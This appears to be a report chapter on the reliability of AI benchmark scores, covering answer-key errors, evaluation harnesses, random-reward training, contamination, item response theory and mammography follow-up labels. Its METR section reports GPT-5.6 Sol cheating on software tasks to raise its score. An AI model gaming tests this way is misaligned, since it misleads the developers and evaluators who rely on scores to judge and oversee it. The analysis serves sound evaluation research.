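Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam than on the original. On the questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Nie and colleagues had tested their validators on 500 questions from the original exam, so some of the verdicts they counted as mistakes may have been correct.

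FrontierMath also contained errors, even though research mathematicians wrote it. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all of those errors had made the keyed answer wrong, a perfect model could have scored at most 58% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, since a problem can contain an error and still have the right answer in its key.

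Programming tests usually grade a program by running it and checking its results, rather than by comparing it with a list of answers. These checks can also contain errors. Chambon and colleagues cite a review of CodeContests, a large collection of competition problems, that found more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems had checks that rejected almost every correct program.

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found the same fault in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks from GitHub. It deliberately examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Because of that selection, the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But these flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the 500, so a model that always wrote correct code could still fail a substantial part of the test.

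OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in the training data of leading models. This makes the flawed checks worse than random noise, because a model that has memorized the original programmer's solution can pass a check that rejects other correct solutions.

### Letting models help to correct the key

Looking for answers that strong models disagree with is an easy way to find suspicious ones, and it helped in most of these audits. But it also gives the models some influence over the key used to grade them, which is a danger even if human experts make every final decision correctly.

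Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the developer asks experts to check only the questions on which the old version disagrees with the key. They will find 40 of the key's 100 errors and miss the other 60, where the old version gave the same wrong answer as the key. After the corrections, the old version gets 810 points on the questions that were keyed correctly from the start, 30 on the corrected ones and 60 on those still keyed wrongly. Its score rises from 87.0% to 90.0%, which is further from its true accuracy of 84.0%.

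The new version can score at most 837 + 40 + 20 = 897 points, or 89.7%. It reaches this only if it answers all 40 corrected questions correctly and all 20 of its repeated mistakes are on questions that nobody checked. The worse model is still ahead, even though the audit has fixed 40 errors and introduced none.

The developer can avoid this by having the experts check every question on which either version disagrees with the key. They then miss only the errors that both versions repeat. Each of these adds one point to both scores, so the difference between the versions is still the true 72 questions. If the developer only wants the difference, the experts can judge just the questions that the two versions answer differently, preferably without knowing which version gave which answer.

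Experts may still be swayed by a model's suggestions. In ReaL, the older of the two projects that checked ImageNet's labels, people accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed, and Guo notes that this can miss errors that no model proposed. In ReImageNet, annotators labelled every image from scratch. The two projects agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, but they differ in more than their use of models' suggestions.

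Replacing the experts with models creates a larger problem, because the models miss most of the errors. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels, and counted an image as mislabelled when both flagged it. On a sample of ImageNet-Hard images with known answers, 76% of the images they both flagged were mislabelled, but they found only 40% of the errors. On ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 errors that the human annotator had identified. A label that these models flag is worth checking, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the label is right.

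The corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam is less exposed to this problem, because experts made the decisions and also reviewed questions independently of the models. But the researchers work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops its Qwen models, and a rise of 7 to 10 points does not by itself confirm the corrections, since scores would also rise if the experts had favoured the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between the models' confidence and the presence of errors, but this evidence is not fully independent, because the models' answers had helped to identify the errors. A count of the corrections that took points away from models would be more informative. Guo's strict scoring took away many points, and an audit that looked only for points models had wrongly been denied would have missed those cases.

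All of these methods need someone who can recognise the right answer. A specialist in the right field may be able to resolve some of the 689 uncertain questions. Others depend on unstated assumptions or on points that experts dispute. For those, a developer needs evidence from outside the test, like the later diagnoses that can correct the labels in breast cancer screening.

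## Higher scores without higher capability: GPT-5.6 Sol and training on random rewards

Even when the answer key is correct, a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with capability. The model may have cheated, the software around it may have improved, or the questions may have been in its training data.

### How to count a model's cheating

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three very different results from the same set of runs. The result it reports for each model is the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model try the same tasks. It then fits a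 curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. The formula gives a success rate of 50% when t equals h, so a ten-hour horizon means a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person ten hours, however long the model spends on them.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by means the task does not allow. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

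| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives an earlier result of at least 16 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's main rival, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be behind that model if its cheating runs count as failures, and may be far ahead if they count as successes.

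The right way to treat cheating depends on what the model would have done without it. Suppose two equally capable versions of a model can each solve five of ten tasks honestly. The old version never cheats, while the new one cheats on four tasks. The table shows the new version's success rate if it cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot solve, and if it cheats only on tasks it cannot solve.

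| Treatment of cheating runs | Old version | New version, cheats on both kinds of task | New version, cheats only when stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Discard | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Count as successes | 50% | 70% | 90% |

No way of handling the cheating runs gives the correct 50% in both situations. If the new version cheats on both kinds of task, METR's standard method makes an equally capable model look damaged. If it cheats only when stuck, discarding the cheating runs makes it look much better than it is. The developer could find out which situation applies by repairing the tests so that cheating no longer works and repeating the four runs.

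### Why long tasks make the uncertainty worse

According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to represent 16 hours or more of human work. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. This helps explain why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

A few runs can change the formula's estimate a lot. If β is 0.5 and the model succeeds on six of ten eight-hour tasks, its estimated horizon is 18 hours. If it succeeds on eight, the estimate is 128 hours. Two more successes multiply the estimate by about seven, and the model wasn't tested on tasks of either estimated length.

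The human times are uncertain too. Paying experts to work on one task for days is expensive, so METR has to estimate how long some tasks would take. If it estimates 40 hours for a task that takes 20, a model that succeeds gets credit for a task twice as long as the one it completed.

Intervals can also be wide for reasons other than cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. He explains that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks available.

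METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. In terms of Bayes' rule, the time horizons had barely changed the odds, so METR relied on what it already had reason to believe from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR said it had not changed its conclusions in response.

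METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks should help to measure stronger models, but the human times are still estimates.

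The update also includes open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Automatic checks cannot grade either kind of task, so the results depend on human judgement.

### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next flagship model scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score takes into account how many actions they need compared with people.

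The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each new state of the game, carries out its moves, and controls which parts of its earlier work remain available to it. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. With Astra, this harness keeps private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

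OpenAI had already complained about the first arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

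The harness can also change the apparent effect of other settings. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at the same settings. A developer testing whether extra reasoning helped would find a large effect with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter.

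Both scores depend on the test conditions, so a claim about Astra's capability has to state them. The 99.9% score is better evidence of whether Astra can solve these games, because the Provider Adapter only gives it better access to its own earlier thinking, not information about the rules or the right moves. The lower score also depends on how well Astra can summarise that thinking in notes. This matters to anyone who has to run Astra with notes, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

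A harness can also do part of the task. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. Astra used it to build maze solvers and search tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A developer comparing two models should use the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so 37.2 points of the apparent improvement came from changing the harness.

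A shared harness can still suit one version better, as a shared prompt did with the happy numbers. Running both versions in both harnesses would show whether the newer one is better in each. If one version did better in one harness and the other version in the other, the developer would have to decide which conditions matter for the intended use.

### Training with random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each training question, and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the resulting improvement depends on the rewards being right.

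They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba, for 300 steps. Separate runs differed only in which answers earned a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 mathematics problems.

| Answers that earned a reward | Change in MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 points |
| Answers that matched the original model's majority answer | +27.1 points |
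| Answers that matched a wrong label | +24.1 points |
| Answers picked at random, with a 50% chance | +21.4 points |
| Answers in the required format | +13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was anywhere from 0.1% to 70%, and only a chance of zero left the model unchanged.

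The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. When Shao and colleagues trained Llama models and OLMo 2 on random or wrong rewards, the models improved little or became worse. OLMo 2 improved significantly only with correct rewards. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore have credited the method with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

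Shao and colleagues trace the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how much an update can change the probability of a token. The rewards alone don't explain the effect, because the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. When rewards are random, a good answer is therefore as likely to lose probability as to gain it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a limit of 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies, while the lower one tends to push the probability back up. For a token with a probability of 0.50, the limits are 0.40 and 0.60, and their effects roughly balance. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to make choices it already strongly favoured.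 When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores, although scores in single runs could rise or fall by chance.

Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, even though it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers, compared with 35.0% of the others. After the training, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. When Shao and colleagues instead made the original model begin each answer by saying it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

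Code explains only part of the score increase. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the MATH-500 score rose as much as before. They suggest that training can also bring out other useful behaviors in the model, such as less repetition.

### Whether the gain appears on fresh problems

Wu and colleagues proposed instead that Qwen had seen the test during its original training and that random rewards helped it recall the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

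If memorised answers caused the gain, it should disappear on problems the model has never seen. If Qwen's general mathematical strength caused it, random rewards should help on those problems too. Wu and colleagues tested these predictions with a program that generates new arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Because exact answers were rare, they gave partial credit for close ones.

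With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, its gains on five-step expressions were small and unstable, and they largely disappeared on ten-step ones. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, its performance collapsed. They concluded that contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

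The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is strong, but the arithmetic test does not show that memory explains the whole gain. If the gain came from writing code, it could also disappear on long sums, because the model cannot run the code to get the answer. The clipping explanation also predicts little change when the model is unsure of its next token, whether or not it has seen the problem. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen, before any training with rewards, stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which is hard to explain if it was only recalling answers.

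A better test would use newly written problems similar to those in MATH-500. Memorised answers would not help with these, but a better way of working still should. AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems written after the models' training data ended, is closer to such a test. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards on AIME 2025, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This favours the memory explanation, but 4.5 points is little more than one problem, and these problems are much harder than most in MATH-500.

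A low starting score may also have exaggerated the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's original score was much higher without the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several such studies, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

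Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review published in October, describes evidence for a third explanation, that stronger models can benefit from random rewards even without contamination. On this account, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The review calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, which suggests that the prompt can bring out abilities the model already has.

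If the gain carried over to new problems, it would be a gain in capability, because the model would be using a good method more consistently, even though it would have learned no mathematics from the rewards. In the latest version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

They recommend running random rewards as a baseline for new training methods, much as a drug trial includes a placebo. In their experiment, correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. That difference is a better estimate of what the correct rewards contributed than the full 29.1-point gain, though it is specific to one model and a test the model had probably seen.

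## Comparing results across many tests and items

A wrong answer key, a new harness or a leaked set of questions can distort one score, but is less likely to distort many different tests in the same way. Psychologists therefore infer an ability from the pattern of many results, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. The pattern can also reveal damage when the total score stays the same, for example if a model starts failing easy questions but gains as many points on hard ones.

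### Tests that should agree and tests that should not

If a developer claims that one model is better than another at mathematics, convergent validity requires different mathematics tests to give similar results. Discriminant validity requires those tests to agree less closely with tests of other subjects, such as history. As Kearns points out, mathematics tests that correlate as closely with a history quiz as with each other may only measure how well models do on tests in general.

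If an update raises a model's scores on several mathematics tests with different formats and sources, while its history score stays the same, the developer has good evidence that the model's mathematics improved. If only one mathematics test shows a gain, leaked questions or practice at that test's format become more likely explanations.

Many benchmarks lack this kind of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The experts accepted fairly weak evidence of validity, such as a suggestion that the design captured what users want, yet only about half of the papers gave any. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, the minimum needed to claim convergent validity.

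Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on questions that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

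These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Comparing individual questions, which psychologists call items, gives more detail than comparing whole tests. As Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains, the theory of that name places items and the ability they measure on a single continuum. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

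P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table shows what the formula predicts for three items, along with the results of a model that does not follow it.

| Difficulty of the item | Ability 1 | Ability 0 | Model that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
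| 0 (medium) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 (hard) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| **Expected total** | **1.95** | **1.50** | **1.95** |

Suppose a test has 100 items at each difficulty. A model's results match the first column of results before an update and the last column after it. Both versions get about 195 items right. The Rasch model estimates ability from the total alone, so it gives both versions an ability of 1. The paired test described earlier would not detect the difference either, because it measures net change and the gains equal the losses.

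At ability 1, the new version should get about 95 of the easy items right, give or take two, but it gets only 60. A general drop in ability from 1 to 0 would make the model miss about 7 more easy items, 23 more medium ones and 15 more hard ones. Missing 35 more easy items suggests a more specific problem, such as a change in how the model formats short answers.

A developer can also check the fit without estimating ability. Take one medium item and one hard item, and consider only the cases in which a model gets exactly one of them right. The odds that it was the medium one are:

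P(medium right, hard wrong) / P(medium wrong, hard right) = exp(2 − 0) ≈ 7.4

Ability cancels out of this calculation, so the odds should be about 7 to 1 for both weak and strong models. For the new version they are (0.65 × 0.30) / (0.35 × 0.70), or about 0.8 to 1, which no level of ability would produce.

Some items may be faulty. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend checking any item on which success correlates weakly or negatively with success on the rest of the test. Errors in the answer key, formatting quirks and leaked questions can cause this. If many strong models fail an item that weaker models pass, that is a reason to suspect the answer key. If other models do as well as expected and only the updated one fails, the update is the more likely cause.

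If the items are sound, the new version has lost capability on easy questions and gained it on hard ones. Whether the update was damaging depends on the stated range of tasks, but it clearly was for a company that uses the model for routine work.

### Looking for several capabilities

The Rasch model assumes that one ability explains every answer. Kearns looked for several, using a method that psychologists apply to personality and intelligence tests. A latent factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, plus an error that belongs to that test alone:

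score = weights × factors + error

In this model, tests of the same capability should have large weights on the same factor (convergent validity) and small weights on the others (discriminant validity).

Earlier researchers had found a factor that affected every test they studied, and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Computer scientists use formulas called scaling laws to predict performance from size. A newer method, observational scaling laws, compresses many test scores into a few components and uses those to predict results on other tests. This method doesn't account for error in individual tests, so a quirk of one test's format can affect the estimate of capability.

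Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model that combines the two approaches. An AI model's size affects its capabilities, as in a scaling law. Those capabilities then affect its scores, with a separate error for each test, as in a latent factor model. An S-shaped curve similar to the Rasch model's relates capability to score, instead of the usual straight line.

The data covered 4,395 AI models with public weights and 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary latent factor model, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation the factors explained, while in the structured model the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the general factor was best explained as a stand-in for model size.

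The results don't fully support this conclusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The change of curve, not the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit.

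The comparison with observational scaling laws is inconclusive too. Kearns held out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the highest fifth of scores on that task. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of 19 tasks, but about 70% of its average advantage came from a single task. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time. Comparing their errors task by task lowers that figure to about 18%, which is still weak evidence that the structured model is better.

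These factors show which abilities tend to be high or low together across thousands of models, but an update changes a single model, usually without changing its size. The update may therefore improve one ability and damage another even if the two normally go together. To find out which abilities updates damage together, researchers would need to run the same analysis on many pairs of old and new versions.

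### One number for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, and Epoch AI updates it as new results arrive. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. It uses the Rasch formula with one addition, a slope α for each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(capability − difficulty)))

Here the score is a model's average on a whole benchmark. A large α means scores rise quickly from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks, so the method could compare an old model with a new one even if they shared no benchmark.

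Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. It rates only models with results from at least four benchmarks. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Other measurements broadly agree with the index. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch-type model to the results of individual attempts at tasks, and its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. This agreement is evidence of convergent validity, but both rankings come from benchmark results, so leaked questions or poor coverage of real work could distort them in the same way.

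A single number also hides differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led overall, 166 to 164, and scored a record 170 on mathematics, but it trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167. A company that switched from Fable 5.1 to Astra for programming would have got a higher overall score but a lower one on software engineering.

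Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the companies had concentrated on different skills. The models did not fit a single scale even though nobody had damaged them.

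The index uses average scores for whole benchmarks, so both versions would enter the calculation at 65% and the problem with the 300 items would not show. Small changes in the index are also hard to interpret, because Epoch AI fits all the models together, and new results for some models can slightly shift the values of others that nobody has retested.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to any single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Because there are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible formula gives it a very different value.

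Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI systems to have abilities that do not follow the human pattern. A system may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one subject. Their main example is the image classifier that mislabels a picture after a change too small for people to see. They disagree with critics who treat such errors as proof that classifiers have not learned the concepts behind their labels. They cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to image features that people cannot detect, and they compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that humans lack intelligence.

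If they are right, a model that passes 60% of easy items and 70% of hard ones may not be damaged. An item's difficulty depends on who took the test before, so "easy" may only mean easy for people or for older models. Similarly, *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It therefore tries a version of Epoch's index with four abilities instead of one.

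The best reply is to compare the model with its own earlier version. A system with unusual abilities may find easy questions hard, but that does not explain why it got worse at them after an update. If the old version passed 95 of 100 easy items and the new one passes 60 under the same conditions, something has gone wrong. The answer key is also easiest to trust on these items, because people can check the answers.

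Before concluding that the model has lost an ability, the developer should try other prompts, since GPT-4's results on happy numbers depended heavily on the instructions. Even a real loss on easy questions would not establish how the model's performance had changed on questions that nobody can answer. If AI abilities are as loosely connected as Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, an update could make a model worse at simple arithmetic and better at research mathematics.

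Performance on different benchmark tasks seems moderately connected. Across the 19 tasks that Kearns studied, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after adjusting for size. But the correlation between understanding sports and working out who is lying was only 0.11. Losses on easy questions are therefore some evidence of damage on hard ones, and stronger evidence when both call for similar skills.

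### Beyond the hardest item with a trusted key

Suppose the hardest items with a trusted answer key have a difficulty of 2. The Rasch model predicts that an AI model with an ability of 6 will pass 98.2% of them, and one with an ability of 8 will pass 99.8%. On 100 items, the expected difference is fewer than two answers. A couple of errors in the answer key could put the weaker model ahead.

Estimates of ability become less precise as scores approach 100%, because each percentage point corresponds to a larger difference in ability. One point corresponds to 0.04 units of ability near a score of 50%, about 0.2 near 95%, and about 1 near 99%. *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the effect with a simplified version of Epoch's index. One hypothetical score gives an ability estimate of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 either way, while a score of 95% gives an estimate of 176, with an uncertainty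 of 4.

The Rasch formula has no finite solution for a score of 100%, because the predicted chance of success reaches 1 only at infinite ability. Fitting it to a perfect score therefore requires an added assumption. Treating the score as 99% puts the AI model's ability 4.6 units above the difficulty of the items, while treating it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version of its index, which builds in assumptions about plausible values. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But Tim H (2026) says in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the treatment of perfect scores still affects the results.

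Estimates of the hardest benchmarks' difficulty are uncertain too. Ho and colleagues had few high scores on the newest benchmarks, and think their method probably overestimated their difficulty. Kearns's predictions for the highest fifth of scores show a similar weakness. The structured model's average squared error was 0.860 on the lower scores used to fit it and 1.156 on the higher ones. For predictions from size alone, the error rose from 1.699 to 3.561. Predictions usually do worse on data not used to fit them, but these were also for better performance than any in the fitted data.

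In all these cases, someone knew the right answers. Without an answer key, a developer cannot place a harder item on the scale, because its difficulty depends on how often models of known ability get it right. An update might also change only the model's answers to questions that nobody can answer. Every score with a key would then stay the same, and so would the index, whether the new answers were better or worse. The developer can therefore only assume that a model with an index of 174 will also beat one with 166 on those questions.

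Contests can extend a scale without needing an answer key for harder questions, because the Rasch formula also works when an opponent's strength replaces an item's difficulty. Chess engine ratings work in much the same way, and a similar formula can rate models in contests where one model answers questions and another criticises the answers.

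## Breast cancer screening, where later diagnoses correct the labels

In some fields, the right answers become known years later. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, may look normal to every radiologist who reads it, and the woman may still be diagnosed with cancer a year later. If an AI model flagged that image, its apparent error may have been an early warning. The later diagnosis can be used to check the model because it does not depend on what the radiologists saw in the original image.

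### How a mammogram gets its label

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) describes breast cancer screening in southern Denmark. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately and call it normal or abnormal. They agree 97% of the time, and a third radiologist settles the other cases. If the result is abnormal, the clinic recalls the woman for further examination, which may include a biopsy (removing a little tissue to check for cancer). Otherwise she waits for the next screening. Researchers later search cancer registries for any diagnosis in the two years after the screening.

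A screen-detected cancer is one that doctors find after a recall. An interval cancer is one they diagnose after radiologists have cleared a woman and before her next screening. The Danish data covered 249,402 mammograms and 2,033 cancers, including 558 interval cancers. Without follow-up, the 558 mammograms that preceded them would have kept the label "no cancer".

Researchers use these labels to calculate two measures:

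sensitivity = flagged women with a known cancer / all women with a known cancer

specificity = cleared women with no known cancer / all women with no known cancer

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. Each new diagnosis changes these figures, even though the AI's answers stay the same.

### How follow-up can reverse a comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Radiologists screen 1,030 women, recall 30, and find cancer in 6 of them. They clear the other 1,000. An AI model reads the same images, but nobody acts on its results. It flags 20 of the 30 recalled women, including 5 of the 6 with cancer. It also flags 10 of the 1,000 women whom the radiologists cleared, and all 10 count as false alarms at first. Over the next two years, doctors diagnose cancer in 4 of those 10 and in 2 women whom neither the radiologists nor the AI had flagged.

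| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before follow-up | 6 of 6 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| False alarms before follow-up | 24 | 25 |
| Specificity before follow-up | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Sensitivity after two years | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| False alarms after two years | 24 | 21 |
| Specificity after two years | 97.6% | 97.9% |

The AI looks worse than the radiologists on both measures before follow-up, but better on both two years later. The radiologists' initial sensitivity had to be 100%, because the only known cancers were the ones they had found. Manheim's example of cancers that experts miss involves the same problem. He doubted that anyone would go back to check, but cancer registries make checking possible.

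Sensitivity measured on real screening data can also change a lot with longer follow-up. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google model on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only screen-detected cancers. They then added 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers that doctors found at the next screening, about three years later. The model had flagged a quarter of each group, so its sensitivity dropped to 54.1%. On the same labels, the first radiologist to read each image had a sensitivity of 43.7%. A developer who tested an old version with short follow-up and a new one with long follow-up could therefore see a large fall in sensitivity even if the two versions were identical.

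### How often a false alarm proves right

The real share of extra alarms that proved right is much smaller than the 4 in 10 in the invented example. Kelly and colleagues' figures imply that the Google model flagged about 6,800 women who had no screen-detected cancer, and that about 280 of them (4%) later received a diagnosis.

A Dutch study, *AI as an independent second reader* (van Winkel, Peters and colleagues, 2025), found a similar result. It simulated a system that recalled a woman if either one radiologist or an AI model flagged her. The system recalled 2,112 women, 282 of whom had screen-detected cancers. Of the other 1,830, 67 were diagnosed within about four years, again about 4%. In Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, van Winkel states that a tumour "often" appears on a later scan after an apparent false alarm. In the simulation, a diagnosis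 did follow some of these alarms, but the great majority were still false about four years later.

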